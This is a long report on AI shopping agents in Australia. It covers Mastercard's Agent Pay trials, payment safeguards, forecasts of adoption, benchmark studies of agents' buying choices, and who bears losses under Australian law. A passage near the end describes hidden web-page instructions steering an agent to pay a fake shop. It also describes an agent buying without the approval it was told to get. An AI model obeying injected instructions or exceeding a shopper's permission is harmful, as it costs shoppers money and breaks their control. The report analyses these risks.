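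Mastercard described these as the first "fully authenticated" agent transactions on its network, which is a narrower claim than the first purchase by an AI agent in Australia. Software could already type a card number into a checkout form. Unlike ordinary card payments, these transactions showed the bank, the shop and the shop's payment provider that an agent was paying.

What the cardholders had to approve is less clear. Mastercard says only that they consented. The Business Council of Australia's *Mastercard*, a short article about the trials, adds that an agent could start a payment only after the system had verified the agent, recorded what the user wanted and received the user's explicit consent. But it also describes the agent choosing an option to suit the customer's budget and then completing the purchase "within defined permissions". Capital Brief's *AI bots buy movie tickets and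 book Thredbo stays in Mastercard trial* describes the bots as buying "autonomously". So the cardholder may have confirmed the purchase by approving a particular film, session and price, or may have set a budget and left the rest to the agent without confirming the purchase.

The companies also disagreed about how much the trials proved. Surin Fernando, who leads Mastercard's products in Australia, told Capital Brief that they showed "we can do this, and could do it at scale". Monica Wegner of Commonwealth Bank called them "early, controlled trials", which fits the evidence better, because two purchases can't show that the payments would work at scale.

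### From registering the agent to the bank's decision

The trials used Agent Pay, a system Mastercard introduced in April 2025, when it also outlined the main parts (Mastercard, 2025). Some of the finer details below come from Eco, a payments technology company that publishes guides to Agent Pay, and may not all apply to the Australian trials.

Before anyone goes shopping, the company behind an agent registers it and Mastercard verifies it. Registration lets shops and banks tell a known agent from a malicious bot, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent shops well. Each card network currently runs its own checks. Colliander (2026) reports in *Betaljättarnas drag* that Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore payments company Ant International are drafting common rules so that an agent approved in one network could pay in all of them.

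Mastercard then replaces the shopper's card number with a payment token. Phones already use tokens for contactless payments, and many shops use them for saved cards. Unlike these, an Agent Pay token belongs to one agent. According to Eco, it can also carry limits for each session and each shop.

Next the shopper has to prove who they are, typically with a fingerprint or face scan on their phone. In a similar trial, where an agent booked a taxi to Hong Kong's airport, Mastercard used passkeys, login keys stored on a person's device. The shopper also decides what the agent may buy and how much it may spend.

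When the agent has chosen a product, it sends the order to the shop and pays with the token. A record of the shopper's permission travels with the token, according to Eco, and Mastercard's network compares the payment with that permission. If they match, the request goes to the bank for its usual funds and fraud checks. Knowing that an agent is paying should help the bank with the fraud checks, because a program may fill in a checkout in ways that would look suspicious from a person.

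PYMNTS's *Mastercard and PayPal Make Trust the Core of Agentic Commerce* describes a planned PayPal pilot in which merchants could accept agents' payments without extra technical work.

### One purchase under the limit and one over it

Suppose the Brisbane shopper allows an agent to spend up to A$200 at a particular sports shop. The agent finds running shoes for A$180 with free delivery and places the order. The token belongs to that agent, the shop is the approved one and the amount is under the limit, so the network passes the request to the bank. The bank approves it, and the shop sends the shoes. If the shopper didn't require the agent to get final approval, they may not learn of the purchase until they get a receipt.

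Suppose the agent adds express delivery for A$25, bringing the total to A$205. Eco says payments outside the permission fail at the network, so the bank never takes the money and the shop has no paid order to send. The agent can switch to standard delivery or ask the shopper for a higher limit.

A shopper can also have the system request approval for larger purchases instead of refusing them. If anything above A$150 needed a fingerprint, the A$180 shoes would go through only after the shopper approved them, and smaller purchases wouldn't need approval.

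How well the limits work depends on how the shopper sets them. A cap of A$200 per purchase would allow two pairs at A$180 each, or A$360. A cap on the whole session would stop the second pair, unless the agent bought it the next day. The shopper can withdraw permission in the bank's app, which makes the token useless. Eco describes this as immediate, but notes that Mastercard hasn't published how long it takes.

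### Which worries the safeguards answer

Three worries in the Commerce and PayPal survey were unapproved purchases, bank account security and getting the wrong product. Agent Pay addresses them to very different degrees.

Tokens mainly protect card details. A thief who copied a token couldn't use it through a different agent or, if the shopper had named a shop, at any other shop. If tokens leaked from the agent's developer, the bank could cancel them and the card would keep working. Tokens don't protect the other information an agent holds, such as the shopper's address, sizes and past purchases, so someone whose main worry is privacy has less reason to feel reassured.

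Whether the system prevents unapproved purchases depends on what a person counts as approval. An agent needs some permission to pay, but a shopper who agreed in March to "running shoes under A$200" may still be startled when a pair arrives in May. Confirming each order removes that risk but makes shopping less convenient.

Spending limits alone would probably not win over most people. *New minds, new markets*, a report by Cognizant, an IT services company that helps businesses adopt AI, draws on a 2024 survey of 8,451 adults in Australia, the United States, Britain and Germany. Only 28% were comfortable with AI reordering and paying for an item costing about $25, compared with 22% at $100 and 18% at $500. Lowering the price from $500 to $25 thus raised acceptance by just 10 points. Most people who objected to the $500 purchase also objected to the $25 one, which suggests that they wanted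 a say in the purchase and not just a smaller risk. The survey also found that 75% were unlikely to let AI reorder and pay for expensive items without their direct authorisation.

Agent Pay can do least about the worry that an agent will buy the wrong product. An agent asked for two tickets to the six o'clock session might buy two for nine o'clock. The cinema, the card and probably the price would be the same, so the payment would pass every check. The Thredbo booking could go wrong in the same way if the agent picked the wrong weekend. Caps and confirmations help contain such mistakes, but they don't make the agent better at choosing.

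Mastercard could in principle compare the goods in the order with what the shopper asked for, but this would need far more information than a normal payment request contains. The Paypers, summarising a Mastercard report, says the scope of a shopper's permission will become an important, checkable part of transactions, which implies that it isn't yet routine. Even with that information, a request for "comfortable shoes for wide feet" is hard to turn into a rule that a payment network can check. A record of the request would be more useful in a dispute over who should bear the loss.

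Some shoppers also worry that AI won't work in their interests. This was the main worry about using AI to find products for 13% of those surveyed, and one person Cognizant interviewed expected an algorithm to follow "the highest bidder". A registered agent with a valid token could still steer people towards shops that pay its developer.

### What has happened since January

Mastercard repeated the trial in New Zealand three weeks later, with almost the same participants. An agent running on Matilda bought tickets from Event Cinemas with a Westpac debit card, and a separate transaction booked a room at a QT hotel in Queenstown. Westpac NZ (2026) said it looked forward to bringing the technology to customers "in the future" and called the Australian transactions a pilot.

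Visa's Australian test programme started in April and runs in what Visa calls "controlled, production-grade environments", meaning systems like those banks use for real payments but closed to the public. ANZ described it as "a first practical step". The participants include ANZ, NAB and three Westpac brands. Commonwealth Bank and Westpac are in Mastercard's trial, so all four of Australia's largest banks have now tested agent payments or signed up to do so. None of them offered the service to ordinary customers in these announcements.

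As far as the companies have disclosed, Australians who pay through Google's Buy button or Meta's Muse are therefore using other arrangements. Eco reports that Mastercard finished extending Agent Pay to all its US cardholders in November 2025, two months before the Australian trials, though having access doesn't mean that cardholders use it. In January, Capital Brief quoted Fernando saying that the capabilities "are here now", while other companies had suggested a wait of 12 to 18 months. For Australian bank customers, the longer estimate has turned out to be more accurate.

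Paying bills may suit AI agents better than shopping does. Chee (2026), in *AXS, Visa and Mastercard partner to let AI agents pay bills*, reports that a planned service in Singapore will let agents pay bills, loans and fines to more than 800 organisations through the payment company AXS, with payment limits and biometric checks. A bill has one correct recipient and one correct amount, and paying it doesn't require judging whether a product suits the buyer, so a payment system can catch most of the mistakes an agent might make.

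In Australia, agents also need shops that will accept their orders. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported the Mastercard trials alongside eBay's decision to ban, from 20 February, agents that place orders "without human review". Registration may persuade shops to accept agents if they block them because they can't tell good bots from bad ones, but it doesn't help if a shop wants to keep customers on its own website. eBay's wording seems to allow agents that ask the user before ordering, so a purchase confirmation may matter to some shops as well as to shoppers.

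### The argument that safeguards will bring adoption

Mastercard's executives accept that people are wary and expect this to change. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Consumer Choice at the Center of Agent Pay* (2026), Chiro Aikat, co-president of its American business, says trust, loyalty, ease of use and control will decide adoption. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, argues in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) that people have to gain confidence through use. On this view, limits and confirmations make the first purchase feel safe, and shoppers gradually loosen the limits after a few good experiences.

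Cognizant cites a fair precedent in people's early resistance to online shopping and mobile phones, which they later came to rely on. It is also encouraging that purchase confirmations appealed to British shoppers in Commerce's survey. But Fourez's argument depends on the early purchases going well. That depends mostly on what the agent chooses, and payment security doesn't improve those choices. The argument also assumes that people want the help, when paying with a saved card is already easy.

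Retailers may be overestimating how comfortable their customers already are with AI shopping. Mastercard's *Adopt with intent* reports that 73% of Australian merchants believe their customers are comfortable letting AI fill a basket and start the checkout, and 42% believe the same of autonomous payments. These figures are shares of merchants rather than shoppers, so they don't directly measure demand, but they are far above the 7% of Australians in Conjointly's survey who would let an agent buy unchecked.

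### Where the 55% came from

In its January announcement, Mastercard cited research suggesting that agentic commerce could "influence" 55% of Australian consumer transactions by 2030, worth up to A$670 billion. The figures match a forecast that Cognizant (2025) published with the consultancy Oxford Economics a year earlier. But that forecast estimated how much people likely to welcome AI would spend, not how much spending agentic commerce would influence.

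*The Influence of AI on Consumer Behaviour* (Oxford Economics, 2025) describes how the researchers forecast 2030 spending by "accelerators", the people keenest on digital technology. They first used British data to identify this group, who were mainly under 45 with higher incomes. They then surveyed people in four countries, including 2,023 Australians, about their openness to AI, and estimated the probability that someone of a given age and income was an accelerator. Finally, they forecast each age and income group's spending in 2030 and multiplied it by that probability.

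If a group of 35-year-olds will spend A$10 billion in 2030 and have a 60% chance of being accelerators, they add A$6 billion to the forecast. That figure includes petrol, haircuts and groceries they buy without asking an AI tool. The method doesn't estimate how many purchases AI will affect or account for payment security, so it can't support the idea that safeguards will bring adoption.

The description of the 55% figure changed as people repeated it. Cognizant's main report attributes up to 55% of purchasing to "AI-friendly consumers". By March 2025, Cognizant's Australian manager was referring to 55% of transactions "influenced by AI" in Consultancy.com.au's *AI could drive over half of consumer spending by 2030 in Australia* (2025). Mastercard then attributed the influence to "AI-powered, agentic commerce", a much narrower category than AI.

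Mastercard also seems to have mistaken the currency of the forecast it quoted. Cognizant's press release gives $669 billion for Australia in a list that starts with the United States, while Cognizant's *Savvy Australian Consumers eager to embrace AI shopping experiences* gives A$903 billion. The smaller number is probably in US dollars, so Mastercard probably understated the forecast.

Even as a forecast of spending by AI-friendly people, the 55% looks high. Cognizant says accelerators make up 25% of consumers, so to do 55% of the spending, they would have to spend on average more than three and a half times as much per person as everyone else. The group could grow by 2030, but part of that growth might be an artefact of fixed income bands. Oxford Economics doesn't mention raising the bands in line with inflation, and if it didn't, ordinary pay rises would reclassify more people as accelerators.

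The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the survey behind it. Cognizant scored people's comfort with AI from 0 to 100 at each stage of shopping, and Australians averaged 48 for learning about products, 40 for using them and 30 for buying. Even the keenest Australian group scored only 37 for buying. Cognizant expects this resistance to fade by 2030, largely because resistance to earlier technologies faded.

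The size of these forecasts depends heavily on what counts as "influence". According to Post & Parcel's *Australia Post*, the postal service expects agentic AI to influence 30% of digital commerce transactions by 2030. Australians spent A$82.6 billion online in 2025, an eighth of Mastercard's A$670 billion. If online spending kept growing at 2025's rate of 13.9%, 30% of it would be about A$47 billion in 2030. In the United States, Cognizant expects AI-friendly people to spend $4.4 trillion, while CFOtech Asia reports a forecast of a quarter as much, $1.1 trillion, in spending through agents.

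Mastercard has since published a larger figure for Australia in *Adopt with intent*, which estimates that AI could influence nearly $1.5 trillion of household spending by 2030. If A$903 billion is 55% of all consumer spending, the total is about A$1.64 trillion, and AI would influence roughly 90% of it. A definition of influence that broad would have to include many purchases in which no agent is involved at checkout.

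## Tests of how well AI agents choose and buy

Some shoppers fear that an AI agent will buy the wrong product, and tests suggest that this fear is partly justified. Payment safeguards can't prevent such mistakes. In 2025, most AI models already chose correctly when given an exact request, such as one for a pink mousepad or a certain brand of toothpaste. They do much worse when the shopper leaves something unsaid, and the order in which a shop lists its products can still affect what they buy.

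### Requests that leave something out

The hardest recent test comes from researchers at the online marketplace Shopee. In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) gave seven models 662 shopping tasks based on real Amazon products and reviews. Each request stated only some of the shopper's requirements. The agent had to look up others in a profile and get the rest by asking the shopper the right questions. It then had to check products' specifications and reviews against those requirements and choose a product within 100 actions.

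The best model got 57.1% of the tasks right. Models met requirements stated in the request more often than hidden ones. An agent shopping for the Brisbane runner might therefore stay under A$200 but never find out that the runner has wide feet.

These tasks hid information on purpose, so the 43% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary orders. Reordering a known brand of coffee, for example, is much easier. Models have also improved since June 2026, so the best ones would probably fail less often now.

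People don't always tell an AI model everything they want. For *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), experts wrote consumer tasks for AI models and at first kept their requests very simple. The models routinely left out details the experts had expected, such as the price or a link to buy the product, so the researchers had to add text to every request spelling out what the user wanted.

### Eight products in a mock shop

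*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how agents choose between products. Its mock online shop showed an agent eight products on a page and recorded which one it picked.

Some of the tests had a single right answer. In the instruction tests, only one product matched the budget, colour or brand in the request. In the price and rating tests, all eight products were identical except that one was cheaper or had a better rating. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. The table gives failure rates for an older and a newer model from each of three companies.

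| Right answer | Claude Sonnet 3.5, then Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, then GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, then 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only pink product | 13.5%, then 3.8% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| The product that is 10% cheaper | 32.5%, then 0% | 6.8%, then 1.2% | 1.2%, then 0% |
| The product that is 1% cheaper | 63.7%, then 0.5% | 25.8%, then 9.3% | 2.8%, then 1.0% |
| The product rated 0.1 higher | 57.3%, then 28.7% | 71.7%, then 15.1% | 0%, then 0% |

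The simple mistakes were disappearing quickly, and all the models in the table are now old. But progress wasn't entirely steady. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came between the two Claude models in the table, missed the better-rated product only 6.7% of the time, so shoppers who moved from it to Sonnet 4 got an agent that made this mistake more often.

Many of these failures would cost a shopper very little. Missing a 1% discount on A$180 shoes, for example, wastes A$1.80. The models' explanations are more worrying. Some models detected no difference between the products. Others identified the cheapest one but rejected it, either because they favoured the "standard" price or because they treated the lower one as a display error.

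### How much position and labels are worth

Most real choices have no single right answer, since one pair of shoes may be cheaper and another may have better reviews. For these choices, Allouah and colleagues measured what influenced the agent. They randomly shuffled eight products, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Each model attempted about 4,000 choices, enough to separate the effect of each feature.

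They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which every product has a score and a higher score means a better chance of selection. A feature's effect on the score can be converted into money by asking how far the price could rise before it cancelled out the benefit:

price multiplier = exp(effect of the feature ÷ size of the price effect).

For Claude Sonnet 4, a product with the "Overall Pick" label could cost about 92% more and be just as likely to sell as it would be without the label. The label added 1.060 to the product's score and the price effect was 1.623, which gives a price multiplier of exp(1.060 ÷ 1.623), or about 1.92.

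Position mattered about as much for some models. Moving a product from the second row to the top row offset a price rise of 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 91% for GPT-4.1, but only 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those rates, Sonnet 4 would be as likely to buy a pair of shoes for A$383 in the top row as for A$180 in the row below. For Gemini, the top-row price would be A$211. The larger figures are rough because the experiment rarely changed prices by that much; about two-thirds stayed between 26% below and 35% above the original.

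For a product with a 10% chance of being selected, an "Overall Pick" label raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, and a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Following the shop's recommendation can be reasonable, since in a real shop it might reflect quality, but it also gives the shop a good deal of power over what an agent buys.

Telling the agent to ignore a product's position barely reduced its effect. When told to put price first, the agent became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though some of the position effect remained. Shoppers who care most about price may therefore benefit from telling the agent that.

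A later poster from the same project reports that these faults persist in newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview). The effect of position still varied by model, and the shop's endorsement still raised sales. The poster gives no figures for the size of these effects.

The position effect may depend on how much reasoning the agent does before it chooses. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position affected the agents' final choice mainly at the lower levels. Some models also tended to neglect products in the middle of the list, and more effort reduced this in every model that did it. More reasoning usually takes more time and computing power, so a cheap or fast agent may be most likely to buy whatever the shop puts at the top.

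Sellers can influence agents too. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two equivalent products, one of which carried a seller's promotional claim, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, mostly with older models, the premium for a claim ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, which is between A$3 and A$39 on the A$180 shoes. Part of the premium may be reasonable, because a claim that many people bought a product is useful information if it is true, but the agents had no way to check.

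### A market where agents buy from agents

In the mock shop, the agent saw everything on one page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested a harder task. The buyer's agent had to find businesses, ask them questions, compare their offers and pay. The study simulated a market of restaurants and building contractors, with AI agents acting for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or outdoor seating.

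They defined a good purchase strictly. The customer's gain was

gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it missed any, and the value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, with outdoor seating. The value is $40, so an $18 meal with outdoor seating gives a gain of $22. A $15 meal without it gives a loss of $15. The best choice is the cheapest one that meets every requirement.

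When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading models did better than taking the cheapest business with the right menu, but no better than picking at random from the businesses that met every requirement. Finding the right businesses was harder for them than choosing between them.

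When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many appeared in the results. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Wadi and Ma's results suggest this may have made it a worse shopper.

The agents also accepted offers far too quickly, taking the first one they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never the third. This harms the customer only if a later offer is better, but an agent that pays before the second offer arrives can't know whether it is. None of the 2026 studies described here repeated this test, so it is unclear how much the fault has shrunk.

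The order of the search results, by contrast, hardly affected the leading models' choices. These models included GPT-4.1, which had strongly favoured the top row in the mock shop. The tests differed in ways that could explain this. The market listed three identical businesses, while the shop showed eight different products, and agents in the market could question a business before deciding.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether dishonest businesses could mislead the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, and the other leading models mostly resisted. Some older or smaller models sent all their payments to the dishonest business. A shopper's protection therefore depends heavily on which model the agent runs on, and the shopper may not know which one it is.

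### Real goods and no approval

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each a $100 budget. Agents then haggled on the employees' behalf for a week without checking any deal with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

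Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers from an AI company trading with their colleagues, so they were probably much more receptive to the idea than most shoppers would be.

Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku for the same item, and the average price was about $20. Buyers with Haiku had no easy way to tell that they could have paid less, and people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

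One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The choice matched his taste, but the interview was short and nobody had told the agent he owned one.

### Would a person have chosen better?

Agents' faults matter less if people share them. Wadi and Ma compared their agents with data on real shoppers and found that the agents looked at more products. Agents and shoppers were both less likely to inspect products further down the list, but the effect was smaller for agents. Only the agents tended to neglect products in the middle.

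Agents in the mock shop also responded to price, with a 1% price rise cutting a product's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%. Allouah and colleagues describe this as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers, but they didn't test people in the same shop. MIT Media Lab included a human baseline when it tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 shopping experiments. It found that order, ratings, price and small nudges largely determined the agents' choices, and it calls the rules they followed simple and brittle.

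Shoppers without an agent often accept a choice the shop has made for them. When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, an algorithm picks the one behind the main "buy" button. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared its picks with those of AI agents, including small and older models. The agents gave more weight to price and ratings, while Amazon's algorithm heavily favoured goods that Amazon sold or shipped itself. Even a mediocre agent might choose better for the shopper than Amazon's algorithm does.

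### What a purchase confirmation can catch

A purchase confirmation lets shoppers catch mistakes they can recognise from the order, such as a wrong size or quantity. The owner of the snowboard would have seen the mistake and stopped that purchase.

This group also includes some unstated needs, but only if the screen shows the right detail. The Brisbane runner could reject a pair marked "standard width", but would have no reason to if the screen showed only the name, size and price.

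A confirmation screen is much less useful for catching a bad comparison. Suppose the agent buys the A$180 shoes because they were in the top row, while another shop had the same pair for A$160. The order matches the shopper's request and is under the limit, so nothing looks wrong. The same is true if the agent took the first offer, believed an exaggerated claim or bargained badly. To find the mistake, the shopper would have to repeat the search they had given to the agent.

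The agent could make these errors easier to spot by explaining its choice and showing two or three alternatives with their prices. That would help when it had found a better product and passed over it, as some models did with the cheapest item in the mock shop, but not in the simulated market, because most agents there never contacted most of the businesses.

Confirmation also works only if people read what they are approving. Someone who has approved 20 correct orders may approve the next one without looking, and people will have less reason to check as agents get better at avoiding obvious mistakes.

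## Who bears the loss in Australia when an AI purchase goes wrong

An Australian who buys through an AI agent keeps the usual right to a refund for faulty goods, but may not be entitled to a refund if the agent ordered the wrong thing. Australia has no liability rules specific to AI shopping agents. Consumer law covers the goods, the ePayments Code covers payments made without the account holder's consent, and the card networks' rules let banks reverse some card payments. These rules all assume that a person decides to buy, so they work worst when a shopper gave an agent permission in advance and then didn't want what it bought.

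### Refunds, unauthorised payments and chargebacks

The Australian Consumer Law gives buyers consumer guarantees, which they can enforce mainly against the business that sold the goods. The goods must be of acceptable quality, match their description and suit any particular purpose the buyer made known to the seller. If the failure is major, the buyer can choose a refund or a replacement. If it is minor, the seller can choose to repair the goods instead. A shop can't remove these rights in its terms of sale, but they don't help a buyer who changes their mind or picks the wrong size.

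The financial regulator ASIC administers the *ePayments Code* (2022), which determines who bears the loss from an unauthorised transaction. The code defines this as a transaction "not authorised by a user", which excludes payments the user makes personally and payments anyone else makes "with the knowledge and consent of a user". How much of an unauthorised payment the cardholder bears depends on the circumstances.

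| Circumstances | Cardholder's share of the loss |
|---|---|
| The cardholder clearly did not contribute to the loss | Nothing |
| The payment needed only an identifier, such as a card number | Nothing |
| The payment needed a passcode, and the bank can't prove that the cardholder contributed | At most A$150 |
| The bank proves that the cardholder contributed through fraud or by breaking the passcode rules | All of it, up to the account's balance and spending limits |
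| The payment happened after the cardholder reported the problem | Nothing |

The passcode rules forbid people from voluntarily disclosing a password or PIN to anyone, including family. They make an exception for services that the bank promotes, endorses or authorises, but a bank doesn't endorse a service merely by failing to block it.

A chargeback reverses a card payment through the cardholder's bank, under card network rules that bind banks and payment providers by contract. A bank can typically request one if the payment was fraudulent, or if the goods never arrived or were not as described. The shop then loses the money unless it successfully disputes the chargeback. If the cardholder passed a 3D Secure identity check, the bank usually bears the loss from fraud instead.

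Chargeback deadlines are usually months long, but a cardholder has six years to report an unauthorised payment under the Code. A bank doesn't have to request a chargeback, but it can't hold the customer liable for more of an unauthorised card payment than if it had requested one.

### The Code is still voluntary

Most banks, credit unions and building societies subscribe to the Code, according to ASIC, but it protects only the customers of subscribers. Subscribers must promise in their contracts to comply, so customers can hold them to it and can usually complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024) adds that dispute resolution schemes treat the Code as good industry practice. The Code's voluntary status therefore matters little to a customer of a large bank, but the developer of a shopping agent owes the shopper nothing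 under the Code unless it subscribes.

The government plans to make the Code mandatory. Australian Treasury's *Regulation of Payment Service Providers* (2026), a March factsheet, describes draft legislation that includes a power to make a revised, mandatory version. Under the draft bill, Australian Treasury's *Treasury Laws Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), the changes would begin 12 months after Royal Assent, so the power could not start before March 2027. The minister would then still have to write the new Code.

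A mandatory Code might not bind an AI company that only chooses products and fills in orders. Regulation Tomorrow's *Regulation of payment service providers* (2026) lists the groups it would apply to as payment service providers, deposit-taking institutions such as banks, and participants in payment systems. An AI company that starts payments could fall into one of these groups.

### The shoes are faulty

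Suppose the sole of the Brisbane runner's A$180 shoes comes off on the third run. The shop pays, because the guarantee of acceptable quality applies whether a person or an AI placed the order. The defect is probably a major failure, so the runner could insist on a refund. The shop could try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the shop refused the refund, the runner could ask the bank for a chargeback. The ePayments Code wouldn't help, because the runner consented to the payment.

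A poor fit is more complicated. A shopper might tell the agent about having wide feet and still receive shoes that are well made but too narrow. If the agent sent the shop only a product code and a size, the shop never knew the shopper's particular purpose.

The consumer law also covers a purpose that the buyer made known to a person who conducted negotiations before the sale. A shopper could argue that the company behind the agent counts as such a person. But that would make the shop responsible for a conversation it never saw, and the shop could reply that the shopper relied on the agent's judgement, not the shop's. The shopper would have a much better claim if the agent had told the shop about the wide feet before ordering.

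An AI agent that can buy from any shop may choose one overseas. Australian law can still apply, but it is hard to enforce against a foreign seller, so a chargeback may be the only practical way to get the money back.

### The agent orders the wrong size

If the shopper asked for a size 10 and the agent ordered a 9, the shopper probably bears the loss, at least at first. The shop sent the size the agent ordered, so it hasn't breached a guarantee and could defend itself against a chargeback. The bank would probably treat the payment as authorised, because the shopper had agreed to pay that shop A$180 for shoes. The Code has a procedure for "mistaken internet payments", but it covers bank transfers to the wrong account, not purchases of the wrong product.

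Many shops voluntarily take back unworn shoes, and the shopper might then lose only the return postage. If the shop refuses returns on sale items, the shopper loses A$180, less whatever they can get by reselling the shoes.

The shopper might have a claim against the company behind the agent, because Australian consumer law requires businesses to provide services with due care and skill. Ordering a size 9 when the shopper typed "size 10" looks like a failure of care. The claim would be weaker if the shopper had asked for "my usual size" or approved a confirmation screen that showed a 9. How the requirement applies to a free chatbot is also open to argument. Few people would go to a tribunal over A$180, so the company will rarely pay even when it is at fault.

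The shop should pay if it caused the mistake, for example by labelling a size 9 as a 10, and probably also if its own chatbot gave the wrong advice. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Mallesons, says Australian organisations will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do.

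This reasoning can also count against shoppers. If an agent is only a tool, the order it places is the shopper's order. Gilbert + Tobin discuss a Singapore case, *Quoine*, in which the court held that cryptocurrency trades made by trading software were binding, even at about 250 times the market price. But that software followed fixed rules. An AI model can respond in ways that neither its user nor its developer expected, so an Australian court might reason differently.

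### The agent buys without asking

Now suppose the shopper told the agent to find shoes under A$200 and ask before paying, but it bought a A$180 pair without asking. The shopper has a good argument for a refund from the bank because they didn't know about the payment or consent to it.

If the bank accepts that the payment was unauthorised, the size of the refund depends on how the agent paid:

- **With a saved card number or payment token:** the shopper should get back the full A$180, because the Code treats both as identifiers.
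- **With a passcode, where it is unclear whether the shopper contributed to the loss:** the shopper could bear A$150 and get back A$30.
- **With a banking password the shopper had given the agent:** the shopper could bear the full A$180 if the bank proved that sharing the password contributed to the loss. This would not apply if the bank had endorsed the agent.

The bank could argue instead that the shopper authorised the payment by connecting a card to the agent and telling it to shop. The Code doesn't specify whether a person has to consent to each payment or can consent to a class of payments in advance. It is also unclear whether "anyone who performs a transaction" includes software. If it doesn't, the bank could argue that the shopper made the payment personally, using the agent as a tool.

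The central difficulty with standing permission is that a shopper can authorise a purchase without wanting it. If a shopper asks an agent to buy running shoes but buys another pair before it does, the agent's purchase is almost certainly authorised, because the agent did what the shopper had asked. An instruction such as "keep me in running shoes" is harder to interpret, since the shopper never said how often to buy. The broader the permission, the harder it is to show that a purchase fell outside it. A payment within a spending limit also looks more like one the shopper agreed to.

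An explicit instruction to ask before buying is therefore valuable evidence, if the shopper can produce it. The bank must keep records that let it trace transactions, but the agent's developer holds the record of the conversation. The competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, has warned that agents could complicate gathering evidence in disputes, according to PPC Land's *Australian watchdog sounds alarm on AI risks marketers need to know*.

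A refund from the bank doesn't settle whether the shopper is bound by the sale. Under the general law, people who let someone appear to act for them can be bound by what that person agrees to, even if that person goes against their private instructions. If courts extended this rule to software, a shop that received a normal-looking order might be entitled to its A$180 even though the bank treated the payment as unauthorised.

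Liability can also depend on the type of card, because the Code's liability rules exclude payment facilities that can never hold more than A$500. Muse can use single-use virtual cards. If one issued for A$180 counts as a separate facility, the rules wouldn't cover it, and the shopper would have to dispute the charge on the card or account that funded it.

If the bank refunds the shopper and succeeds with a chargeback, the shop bears the loss, though it did nothing wrong. Australia's small business ombudsman (ASBFEO) warns in its 2026 submission to the Reserve Bank, *Review of Payments System Regulation*, that mistaken and unauthorised purchases by agents may increase chargebacks. It adds that the fees for handling a dispute can exceed the value of the sale. The company whose agent ignored the instruction pays nothing unless someone makes a separate claim against it.

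### A criminal takes over the agent

If a criminal broke into the shopper's account with the AI company and had A$180 shoes sent to another address, the payment would clearly be unauthorised. The shopper would usually pay nothing, or at most A$150 if the payment needed a passcode. They could lose more if they had shared a passcode or been unreasonably slow to report its theft. The bank or the shop would bear the rest of the loss, depending on the card network's rules and whether the cardholder's identity was checked.

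A criminal can also manipulate an agent without breaking into an account, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. Suppose those instructions send the agent to a fake shop, where it pays A$180 for shoes that never arrive. The shopper had allowed the agent to buy shoes at that price, so the bank might treat the payment as authorised, as it might if a scammer had persuaded the shopper to pay. The best remedy would then be a chargeback for non-delivery.

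That remedy depends on paying by card. In *RBA Review of Payments System Regulation* (2026), a submission on behalf of mutual banks and credit unions, the Customer Owned Banking Association says payments directly between bank accounts lack mature systems for chargebacks, disputes and liability. It wants these payments to have protections similar to those for cards. It also asks who should bear the loss when an agent is "rogue, erroneous, manipulated", and who is liable for fraud when an agent pays on the basis of the cardholder's consent.

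### What regulators and consumer groups have said

The Australian Treasury is the most confident that existing law can deal with AI products. Its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found the law "broadly capable of adapting" to them when combined with other legal frameworks, though some provisions could be clearer. The government has promised to keep reviewing the law as agentic AI develops.

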